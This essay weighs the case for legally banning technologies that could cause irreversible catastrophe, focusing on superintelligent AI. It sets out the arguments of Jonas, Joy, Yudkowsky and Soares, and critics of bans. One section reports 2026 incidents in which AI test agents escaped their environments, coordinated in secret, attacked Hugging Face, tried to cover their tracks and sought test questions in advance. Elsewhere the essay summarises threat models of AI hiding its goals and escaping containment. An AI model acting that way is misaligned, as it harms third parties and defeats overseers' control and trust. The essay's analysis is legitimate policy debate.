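# Should Some Technologies Be Forbidden Because They Could Cause Irreversible Catastrophe?

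## The argument for forbidding a technology, and the terms it uses

Governments allow most dangerous technologies, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and pesticides, and manage their risks through some mix of permits, inspections and compensation for victims. They have outlawed a few others entirely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines share the claim that some risks are intolerable and call for "prohibition rather than managed mitigation."

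Some scientists, philosophers and campaigners want to ban other technologies too, including certain kinds of biology and advanced AI. They want the ban to be worldwide and legally binding, because the worst outcome would be a catastrophe that nobody could undo. Others share their fear but oppose a ban, because they think it would fail or that ordinary regulation would be enough.

### Red lines, catastrophes and what cannot be undone

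A red line is a rule that forbids an act or a technology without exception, whatever its benefits. A drug regulator, by contrast, weighs the benefits of each medicine against its side effects, approving some and refusing others.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by members of a council on AI, distinguishes red lines on what people may do with an AI system from red lines on what the system itself may do. A ban on building the system is stricter than either, and the dispute here is over that kind of ban.

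Hard law means legally binding rules that carry sanctions, such as treaties and statutes. Soft law covers pledges, guidelines and codes of conduct. A red line can take either form. The European Union's AI Act bans public social scoring by statute, while the safety commitments that AI companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul are voluntary. People who want to forbid a technology nearly always want hard law, because a pledge restrains only those who make it, and they can withdraw it.

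A moratorium is a temporary ban, or one that lasts until stated conditions are met. Relinquishment is a decision not to develop something one could develop, and a single laboratory or country can make it without any law.

A global catastrophe is worldwide harm from which recovery is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of humanity or an equally grave economic collapse. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, grade disasters by the share of humanity involved, how badly those people suffer and how long a return to normal takes. An existential catastrophe has the maximum score on all three, but recovery time matters most to the argument for a ban.

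Not everyone accepts the wider definition of "existential." A U.S. law of December 2022 defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction. Cremer and Kemp, two researchers critical of their own field, object that defining the term by lost future value ties it to one group's ethics, which most people do not share. The choice of definition affects who has reason to support a ban. Nearly everyone wants humanity to survive, but justifying a ban that protects humanity's "potential" requires some agreement about what that potential is.

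The argument also uses the term "irreversibility", which can cover almost anything. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) observes that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon, for example, never gets the afternoon back. Environmentalists plainly mean something more, and Sunstein distinguishes several possible meanings.

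In the everyday sense, a harm is irreversible when restoring the earlier state is impossible or extremely difficult. Sunstein treats this as a matter of degree. Losing a forest is often less irreversible than the deaths of 200 people from a year of air pollution, because people can regrow many forests if they are willing to pay and wait. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), he writes that a loss is irreparable when nothing can restore what was there before, or when whatever can be done is not enough. A harm must also be grave to justify forbidding a technology, since some permanent losses, such as losing a wisdom tooth, are minor.

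Economists use "irreversible" differently, to describe a decision that sinks a cost nobody can recover and so gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The classic example, from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, is a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it next year, but they cannot reverse a decision to log. While they do not know what the forest is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called the option value, and is worth paying something for.

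Option value gives bans some support, because a parliament can repeal a ban but cannot undo an extinction. However, Fisher's version of the reasoning applies only where time is likely to reduce the uncertainty. It therefore supports a moratorium until people know more, and a permanent prohibition would need some further argument. Restricting a technology can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people who needed a forbidden medicine. Sunstein's example is climate policy, where cutting fossil fuels may mean more nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own. Zeng and colleagues describe, but exclude from their study, a scenario in which a worldwide halt to AI leaves humanity without the tools to stop climate change and economic collapse.

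### The argument, premise by premise

With those terms in place, the case for a ban runs as follows.

1. The technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the first failure.
3. Liability and punishment after the fact could therefore neither deter the catastrophe nor repair it.
4. No safeguard short of not building the technology is reliable enough.
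5. A legal ban would in fact prevent the catastrophe.
6. So the law should forbid the technology.

The argument also has an unstated step between the fifth line and the last. To reach the conclusion, someone who accepts all five premises must still judge that avoiding the catastrophe matters more than everything the technology would have provided. Few people would hesitate to make that judgment if the catastrophe were extinction and the odds were substantial, but many would if the odds were tiny.

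The dispute about probability begins at premise 1 because the word "could" covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance. A rule that forbids everything that could conceivably lead to disaster would forbid a great deal.

Premise 2 restricts the argument more than its defenders tend to admit. Humanity recovers from a global catastrophe, as defined above. The deaths are horrifying and permanent, but the survivors can investigate, change the rules and try again. Only an existential catastrophe rules out learning altogether. If a technology's worst case is a terrible war or pandemic that most people survive, someone who wants to ban it has to argue that the harm is too great to accept as a way of learning, not that learning would be impossible.

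Those who prefer regulation to prohibition mostly dispute premise 4, the claim that no safeguard is good enough. Premise 5, that a ban would work, draws the widest range of objections. Some critics say that nobody has ever left a tempting technology unbuilt for long. Others point to the mixed record of weapons treaties. Lawyers ask how a statute can describe a technology that does not exist yet. Even a well-drafted ban depends for decades on inspectors who can find violations and governments willing to act on them. However frightening the technology is, the conclusion fails if any one of these objections succeeds completely.

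### Crashes, courts and licences

The argument for forbidding a technology has to address the success of the ordinary approach in fields such as aviation. The state certifies an aircraft design before passengers board, licenses the pilots, requires compensation for victims' families after a crash, and investigates the cause. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners to carry paying passengers, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed all 56 people aboard. Investigators put a Comet fuselage in a tank of water, repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights, and found that the metal failed from fatigue, a result that designers of later jets could use.

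This method works only if each failure is small compared with the society that suffers it. Zeng and colleagues call it reactive, because the rules keep changing in response to harms. They contrast it with a preventive approach that starts from distrust of the technology and sets limits before anything has gone wrong. Regulators call measures such as licensing and certification *ex ante* (before the event), and fines and liability *ex post* (after it). Aviation relies on both, and its *ex ante* rules are good largely because people learned from past crashes what to put in them.

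Making companies liable for harm compensates victims and gives the companies a reason to be careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability is enough or the state should regulate directly: how much private parties know about the risk compared with the authorities, whether they could pay in full for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

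For catastrophes, the inability to pay matters most. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a process that could do $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would cut the chance of disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society (a thousandth of $1 trillion) but only $10 million to the company, which cannot lose more than the $10 billion it owns. If the safeguard costs $50 million, a company that looks only at its own losses will not buy it. In general, society should multiply the probability of disaster by the full harm, while the company multiplies it by the harm or its own assets, whichever is smaller. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay what it owes "judgment-proof."

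Nuclear liability law tries to manage this problem. It makes liability strict (the responsible party pays whether or not it was at fault), exclusive (claims go to that party alone) and capped. The cap makes the risk insurable, and bankruptcy would limit the payout even without it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends the same model for developers of the most advanced AI systems.

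Such schemes assume that both the payer and the claimant survive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls literally existential risks "obviously (commercially) uninsurable." *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort, but concedes in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. So premise 3's claim about repair looks secure, at least for existential catastrophes.

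The part about deterrence is weaker. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, argues that liability, fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to irreversible loss of human control. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose a developer must put up money before releasing a system and loses that money if something goes badly wrong. Because the developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable or final, its fear of losing the money in a survivable failure makes it more careful about both.

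That seems right, but only if the two kinds of failure have similar causes, so that the same care prevents both, and if an authority is strong enough to demand the money in advance. An authority that can do that is already regulating before the event, which is how Shavell thought serious hazards to health and the environment should be controlled.

Even where liability fails, a ban is not the only alternative, because regulators can require inspection, testing and certification, as they do in most dangerous industries. They can also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends extra precautions against both irreversible harms and worst cases, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses his reasoning to justify regulating AI before the evidence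 of an existential threat is conclusive. This reasoning supports acting early, but it leaves open whether to license a technology or prohibit it.

Premise 4 is needed to justify a ban rather than licences. Its best-known support comes from the study of industrial accidents. In *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for a 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons, Borrie argues that significant risk is inherent in systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads quickly to others. He says that deterrence requires nuclear weapons control to be such a system, so nobody can eliminate the risk of an accidental detonation. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed this theory, interprets catastrophes as warnings to abandon some technologies, but to redesign others and regulate the rest. He does so in a passage from the end of his book, reproduced on a slide in CAIDA's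 *normal accidents*.

Perrow's sorting shows the difficulty with premise 4. Nobody can eliminate the risk of an airliner crashing, but people still fly. What counts as "reliable enough" depends on how much harm a failure would do, so a failure rate that is excellent for aircraft could be intolerable for a technology if a single failure would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

Strict licensing can also amount to a ban. The essay on the OECD's website proposes that regulators set the required level of safety by what humanity needs, even if no developer yet knows how to reach it. If nobody can obtain a licence, the requirement is in practice a moratorium that lasts until somebody works out how to meet the standard.

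### If the feasible will be done anyway

The inevitability thesis, which shapes the debate about premise 5, holds that someone will do whatever is technically feasible, regardless of what others decide.

It is most often used to argue against bans, on the grounds that if one country forbids a technology, another will build it, leaving the cautious country with the danger but not the benefits. Zeng and colleagues report the view that proposals for relinquishment are "historically unfeasible," though they themselves argue for red lines. The thesis is also used to argue for universal bans. If individual restraint achieves nothing because somebody else will always go ahead, then only restraint that binds everybody at once is worth having. Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis has made this second use well known.

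The two camps can share the premise because they read it differently. Taken literally, it means that someone will build the technology no matter what anyone does, so a global treaty would be as useless as a national ban. Those who want global limits take it to mean that someone will build the technology unless an authority can stop every builder. The real disagreement is then over whether such an authority is possible and whether it would be worse than the danger.

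There are four positions in this debate. One group holds that some technologies are too dangerous for anyone ever to build, and that people can and should choose not to build them. A second group thinks bans are futile because what can be built will be built, so the effort is better spent on preparing for it. A third group shares that expectation but concludes that only binding global limits, backed by the power to enforce them, can prevent the catastrophe. The last group would keep dangerous technologies legal and tighten regulation as the danger grows, because a ban gives up too much and good safeguards can achieve most of what a ban would.

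## The view that some technologies should never be built

### Jonas and the forecast of disaster

The best-known moral argument for leaving some technologies unbuilt comes from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had outgrown traditional ethics. His essay *Technology and Responsibility*, written a few years earlier, had begun the argument. It said that older moral theories all assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could readily work out what was good for them, and that their actions did not have far-reaching effects. Someone who lied or stole usually harmed a neighbour, and soon, whereas modern industry can harm people who will live centuries from now, in ways that nobody can predict.

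Jonas concluded that when forecasts about a technology conflict, people should act on the bad one and "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He reasoned that the stakes are enormous and the predictions poor. He also thought that large technical projects gather a momentum of their own, which makes them easiest to refuse at the start.

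Jonas called his method a "heuristics of fear." He argued that people should deliberately imagine what a technology might do to their descendants, because they often discover what they value only when they picture losing it. People have to teach themselves this fear, unlike the fear of a loaded gun, because nobody alive today will suffer the harms of the 23rd century.

Jonas then argued that nobody may ever gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole." He accepted that all action involves some risk, and that people may stake what belongs to them. In an emergency, he thought, a leader may even risk a nation's existence, but only to save it from a great evil, never to improve a life that is already tolerable. He considered an individual's right to suicide debatable, but held that humanity has no such right.

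The word "essence" makes the rule broader than a rule against extinction. Jonas also feared genetic engineering that would leave people alive but no longer human as he understood it. Anyone who adopts this part of the rule has to say what humanity ought to be. People who define existential catastrophe by lost potential face the same difficulty.

Jonas tried to prove that humanity ought to exist. As the sociologist Daniel Chernilo explains in *Responsibility* (2017), the proof starts from the biological premise that every living thing works to keep itself alive. Its existence therefore already has value for it, and Jonas inferred that existence as such ought to be preferred to nothingness. Many philosophers would reply that facts about what organisms do cannot establish what ought to be. In an endnote that Dinneen discusses, Jonas conceded that his starting point "exploits a spontaneous preference."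 This concession hardly weakens the case for a ban, because almost everyone shares the preference.

Jonas's treatment of failed predictions is more troubling. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his complaint that it would be unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, since they raise the alarm to prevent the disaster. That is fair when an engineer reports a crack in a bridge and somebody repairs it. But if a disaster that never happens cannot count against the person who predicted it, people need some other way to tell good warnings from bad ones. Jonas offers little help, because he would treat a possible disaster of this size as if it were certain. He leaves open how remote a possibility must be before people may ignore it.

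He also did not draw up a list of technologies to ban. He worried most about slow ecological ruin from rising production, consumption and population, and thought that plain fear would mostly be enough to prevent nuclear war. He doubted that democracies could impose the necessary austerity on themselves and wrote about the possible need for a benign tyranny. Dinneen reads those passages as a further use of fear, meant to make people change voluntarily while they still can.

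### Joy and the things that copy themselves

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, targeted genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules) in his April 2000 *Wired* magazine article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us."

Joy thought self-replication set these technologies apart. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a machine that can build copies of itself may begin as a single specimen and multiply. If it doubled every hour and nothing stopped it, one specimen would become about a thousand in 10 hours, a million in 20 and a billion in 30. The size of an accident would then depend very little on how much escaped, and a small laboratory could cause as large a disaster as a big one.

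Joy also worried that the newer technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and even individuals. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants, so in practice only states have done it, but he expected the newer technologies to need mainly knowledge. Guarding materials would not prevent their misuse, so he called for relinquishment, which for him meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He was encouraged by the countries that had given up biological weapons, and he wanted inspections of a similar kind. He also wanted scientists and engineers to take an ethical oath and have the courage to report violations.

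His nanotechnology example has become less convincing. Joy feared tiny machines that would consume the living world as they multiplied, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler had made famous in 1986. Such machines remain hypothetical, and in 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that useful molecular manufacturing would not need self-replicating machines. Joy's reasoning does not depend on that example, since microbes already copy themselves and software is easy to copy. However, he also worried about technologies that need only knowledge and a small laboratory, and a ban on those would be unusually hard to enforce.

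### Choosing by the worst case

Jonas and Joy both judge the choice by its worst possible outcome. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must either build a technology or forbid it, and does not know whether anyone could control it. The numbers below are invented, and zero represents life as it is now.

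| | People can control it | It escapes control | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it | +100 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Forbid it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin requires forbidding the technology. It would require the same if the bad outcome were only −1, or if the benefit were a billion, because only the worst outcome of each option counts. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1975 how odd the results can be. Someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires staying in New York.

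Defenders of maximin therefore restrict it to special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), took three conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice and added a requirement that the threats be realistic. On his account, maximin is reasonable when:

- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
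- the other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept;
- the threats are realistic, so that nobody has to plan around fantasies.

Harsanyi's traveller fails this test, because airlines' safety records supply good probabilities and the better job matters a great deal.

Campaigners now most want to forbid artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses human cognitive ability in most fields. Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but there are no reliable estimates of its probability. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but that figure is not based on a record of past cases. It is harder to say whether the threat is realistic, because doing so requires a rough judgment of its probability.

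The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. If a technology could cure most cancers, people with cancer would care very much about the +100. Advocates of a ban reply that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. In *Statement*, the physicist Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, says that controllable AI tools can drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. His claim raises the value in the bottom row of the table. If permitted AI is worth 80, building superintelligence adds only 20, which is easier to give up. Anyone who thinks the greatest benefits require the most capable systems will not accept the figure of 80.

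The word "guarantees" in the condition also matters, because maximin favours the ban only if the ban is certain to hold. The zero in the lower right cell assumes that it does. If somebody else might build the technology in secret, that cell also becomes −1,000,000, both rows have the same worst outcome, and maximin no longer favours the ban. The same happens if a world without the technology might be destroyed by something the technology would have prevented.

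### Superintelligence as the present case

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. If they are right, an ordinary weighing of harms and benefits is enough to rule out building it, without relying on maximin.

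The book is a popular one, and its argument runs through stories and analogies. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, rebuild one interpretation of it in the form that engineers use for safety cases, as a top claim resting on four others:

1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence, because AI becomes more capable with more computing power and data, and no barrier stands in the way.
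2. The result would not share human goals. Developers train these systems rather than designing them line by line, and cannot specify or inspect the goals that training produces. Almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power, and a system merely indifferent to people could still kill them.
3. Such a system would escape containment and overpower humanity.
4. The first fatal failure would be the last, and the system would hide its intentions until people had already lost control.

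The argument holds only if all four steps are true. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it, should give the whole argument about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That is far below the certainty in the book's title, but most people would refuse to board an aircraft with that risk of crashing. Anyone comfortable with building superintelligence has to doubt at least one of the steps very strongly.

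The evidence for the steps varies in quality. For the claim about goals, Barrett and colleagues cite experiments with the video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an AI to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran to the right-hand end anyway, so it had learned a different goal than they intended. The experiments passed peer review, but they concern narrow systems, and researchers dispute how far they apply to large language models. The link between computing power and capability has held so far, but Barrett and colleagues question whether it will hold up to superintelligence. They also suspect that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the argument.

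Others make the same demand with a less detailed theory. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The signatories would lift it only when scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and when the public strongly supports it. They include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who also signed, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that there are more than 800 prominent signatories.

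The prohibition on superintelligence is a moratorium because it has conditions for ending, and Hunt uses that word in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The policy analyst Dean Ball asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Marketing AI Institute reports that he expects the signatories would eventually need an official institution to build it, which would give a group of governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever made.

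Browne's example of the first atomic test partly answers Ball. Before the test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. So people can sometimes establish that a technology is safe before they build it, if they have a good enough theory. Browne argues that no such theory exists for machines more intelligent than people. If he is right, Ball has found a reason why the moratorium might last a very long time, which some of its supporters would welcome. Ball's objection about who would decide is stronger, because the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public consents.

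Browne also echoes Joy, writing that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, likewise argued in a June 2026 essay for the online magazine Persuasion that nuclear weapons are tools that people use, whereas superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives.

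### What the 2026 break-ins show

Enikos' *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis, describes events in the summer of 2026 that gave this argument a concrete example. In July, OpenAI was testing more than 1,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents got out of their test environments, exchanged messages on hidden boards and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of them took part over several days, though nobody had told them to. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the model knew it was breaking the rules, and at one point the agents looked for ways to cover their tracks. A different group of OpenAI agents had been on the internet since May and had entered an abandoned German-language wiki, where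 they looked for ways to see test questions in advance.

Aguirre infers that AI companies "have already lost control of their products," and Miotti counts the attack among the reasons for an immediate ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects the proposal from several AI companies' chief executives to "pace" development, because slower development would still lead to superintelligence. The standfirst of his *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot." Miotti also doubts that the companies will restrain themselves. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), he and his colleague Bilge cite a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous.

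The incidents do support part of the case, since they show that agents can break a rule they understand, cooperate without being told to and get past a leading company's barriers. They also show that the company may be slow to notice. According to its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

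The agents' behaviour does not show that a superintelligence would kill everyone. These agents were not superintelligent, and people contained them and reconstructed what they had done. METR, a research group that OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. That looks more like cheating in an exam than an attempt to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that they predict this, since they argue that dangerous behaviour grows out of ordinary goals. But the failure of one company's barriers does not prove that all barriers must fail, and a regulator could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needed better ones.

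The incidents count slightly against the argument's claim that AI systems will hide their intentions until people have lost control. In these cases people got a warning, and the damage was small enough that they could learn from it. An advocate of a ban can answer that weak systems get caught but a much stronger one might not. That may well be true, but incidents involving weak systems can't establish it.

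### From "dangerous" to "a treaty, now"

Even if all four steps are correct, a head of government would still have to decide whether to sign a treaty. Barrett and colleagues find that this decision depends on two further claims: that an international treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that states must conclude it now. They write that the book argues these "far less fully." The book's framing also leaves out what a country could do alone and the possibility of training AI by safer methods.

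Barrett and colleagues find an asymmetry that helps the advocates. If states wrongly halt development, they lose economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind countries that carry on, whereas if they wrongly continue, everyone dies. Barrett and colleagues note that states could reverse either choice, by withdrawing from the treaty or by joining it later. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though, states could join later only until somebody builds the machine.

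The gap in the argument matters because people who share the fear choose different remedies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors want to spread the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. Kokotajlo says this would give society more time to solve the problems. The U.S. vice president read the group's earlier essay, *AI 2027*. Aguirre, whose institute published the October 2025 statement, asked governments in September 2026 for licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself.

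In Persuasion, Miotti argues for a treaty because nobody is close to a technical solution, and a scientist who found one could not stop a rival company or country from going ahead without it. He says only an international prohibition would bind those rivals. He thinks governments could monitor compliance because a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and because satellites can see the data centres. He does not want a global regulator, and in his September article he proposes that a coalition of strong countries ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else.

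This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on one careful company or country, but it works less well against Kokotajlo. Slowing down is useless only if the extra time produces no solution, and the October 2025 signatories allow that a solution might come, since they set conditions for lifting their ban. A long slowdown and a conditional ban both give people more time to find one. If that time runs out without a solution, the main difference is that development continues under a slowdown but stays illegal under the ban.

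Miotti argues that the chance to monitor is disappearing because algorithms are improving and chips are becoming more efficient. Within a few years, building superintelligence might take so little equipment that inspectors could not find it. Hinton has warned that the U.S. Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams.

If Miotti's forecast is right, however, the treaty he wants is also at risk. An agreement that depends on watching large data centres would stop working once builders no longer need them, no matter when states sign it. To last, it would have to restrain the research that makes AI cheaper to build. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and their draft treaty also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI." Their ban would therefore cover some research as well as ASI itself, much as Joy proposed in 2000.

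## The view that bans are futile because what can be built will be built

A treaty like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would have to hold back researchers in every country for as long as the danger lasted. Many people who share some of their fear think no law could do that, because somebody would build the technology anyway.

### From von Neumann to Bostrom

*Can we survive technology?* (1955), by the mathematician John von Neumann, is the best-known early statement of this view. Von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb and was serving on the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, but he was writing about technology in general. He argued that since the mid-eighteenth century, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by expanding into more territory and forming larger political units. By the 1950s, in his view, they were running out of room, while the effects of new technologies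 could reach anywhere on earth.

Von Neumann called forbidding the most dangerous inventions a "pseudosolution." He thought that nobody could separate dangerous science from useful science for long. Because military rivalry rewards whoever breaks a ban, somebody would have to enforce it worldwide, and an authority strong enough to do so could exist only in a world that had already solved its international problems. His main objection was that forbidding invention went against "the whole ethos of the industrial age," and he thought people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

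He offered no cure in its place. He would have preferred to abolish war but doubted people would manage it. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions."

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul is often cited for the same conclusion, though his view was different. By "technique" he meant every rationally ordered method of making human activity more efficient, including office routines as well as machines. According to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis, he argued that technique as a whole had outgrown human control, even if people could still govern individual technologies. In *The Technological System*, he mocked writers who thought a change of values would be enough to regain control. He also accepted that no technology develops outside its economic, political and intellectual context. His argument therefore supports critics of any particular ban less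 than they may suppose, since a government could forbid one weapon while its society remained devoted to efficiency.

Hasan Ozbekhan, who worked at the System Development Corporation in California, supplied the slogan "can" implies "ought" in the subtitle of *The Triumph of Technology* (1967). It reverses the philosophers' maxim that "ought" implies "can," which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In the book-chapter version, Ozbekhan called the phrase almost a riddle and connected it with a civilization that views technology as triumphant. He discussed it in terms of normative planning, which means deciding what is worth doing before working out how to do it.

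People often attribute the bluntest version, "what can be made will be made," to Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography. The wording varies, and people often don't cite anything Gabor wrote. His documented remarks suggest a different view. Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes* cites his 1970 book *Innovations*, where he wrote that the most urgent problem for technology was repairing the damage done by earlier technology. *You can't predict the future by inventing it* quotes his 1963 statement that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." Someone who believed this is unlikely to have proposed a rule that leaves people no choice, so it is safer to treat the rule as anonymous.

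Bostrom (2009) gives the most careful version in *The Future of Humanity* and calls it the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease," people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" means consistent with the laws of physics and the materials available. In his view, neglecting one line of research won't prevent this, because people will reach the same capability by another route, or general progress will make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* drops his restriction to important basic capabilities and includes every capability that the laws of physics allow.

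### Eventually, soon, or as a duty

The sentence "what can be built will be built" can express three different claims.

The long-run version of this view is that someone will eventually build the technology if research continues. Bostrom's conjecture, for example, sets no date, so it is compatible with a ban that holds for 200 years.

As a claim about the near future, "what can be built will be built" means that someone will build the technology soon, even if it is banned. The argument that bans are futile depends on this claim, because a ban that works for two centuries is not futile. "Soon" has to mean before the ban has done any good, and how long that takes depends on the danger. A five-year delay helps a great deal if a vaccine is four years away, but little if nobody is working on a defence.

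Ozbekhan's slogan describes the motives of people who treat their ability to do something as a reason, or even a duty, to do it. This way of thinking would help to explain why they build so much of what is feasible, but it is a habit that people can criticize and change. Von Neumann did not share it. Discussing deliberate changes to the climate, he wrote, "What could be done, of course, is no index to what should be done."

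The record of invention gives fairly good support to the claim that what can be built will eventually be built. Showing that a ban would fail soon requires evidence of some force that would defeat the law quickly, though people often cite the same record for this too. Critics of bans have proposed several such forces.

### Why a ban might fail

Von Neumann thought that, in the long run, the parts of science depend on one another so heavily that only an end to all technological progress would keep any one of them from advancing. In the short run, he argued, useful and harmful techniques are so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." The same methods release nuclear energy in a power station and in a bomb, and anyone who learned to improve the climate would know how to damage an enemy's. He thought that the more useful a technique was, the more it could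 destabilize the world.

As evidence, he cited the effort to keep secret military science separate from open science. He estimated that such secrecy lasted perhaps five years, and that any division between useful and harmful subjects would disappear within a decade.

However, how well secrecy works is an imperfect guide to how well a ban would work. A secret project has many people producing the knowledge that the government wants to contain, whereas a ban tries to stop anyone from producing it. A ban can also cover a product but not the knowledge behind it. For example, chemists may understand nerve agents that the law forbids them to make. Von Neumann's argument is most convincing where people with the permitted knowledge can make the forbidden thing quickly and cheaply.

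Another problem is that people can make the same discovery independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the U.S. patent office on 14 February 1876. "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 article by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. This record is discouraging for a scientist who hopes to prevent a technology by refusing to work on it, but less discouraging for a legislator. Inventors who never met still read much of the same science and hoped to sell to the same customers, so a law that removes the funding and the market affects all of them within its jurisdiction.

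As a technology gets cheaper, a ban on it must restrain more people. Suppose a project costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every two years. After 20 years it costs about $1 million, and the authorities have to watch thousands of organizations instead of a few governments and large companies. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a similar problem in biology, where scarce laboratory skill has been a barrier to making weapons and AI may lower it. But costs fall partly because people keep working on a technology, so banning the direct work should slow the decline. It would not stop the decline, because permitted research in neighbouring fields would still make the forbidden project easier.

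Rivalry gives people a reason to exploit any gap in a ban. Von Neumann wrote of a "competitive premium on infringement": if a technique has military uses, a country that secretly breaks the ban gains an advantage over those that obey. In a shorter 2009 chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom writes that when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. But a country that gives up one technology loses less than one that gives up growth altogether, and may lose nothing if the technology would harm it as much as its enemies. No army gains from a pathogen that it cannot keep away from its own population. Governments can misjudge this, however, and a race can begin because each side wrongly believes it could control what it builds.

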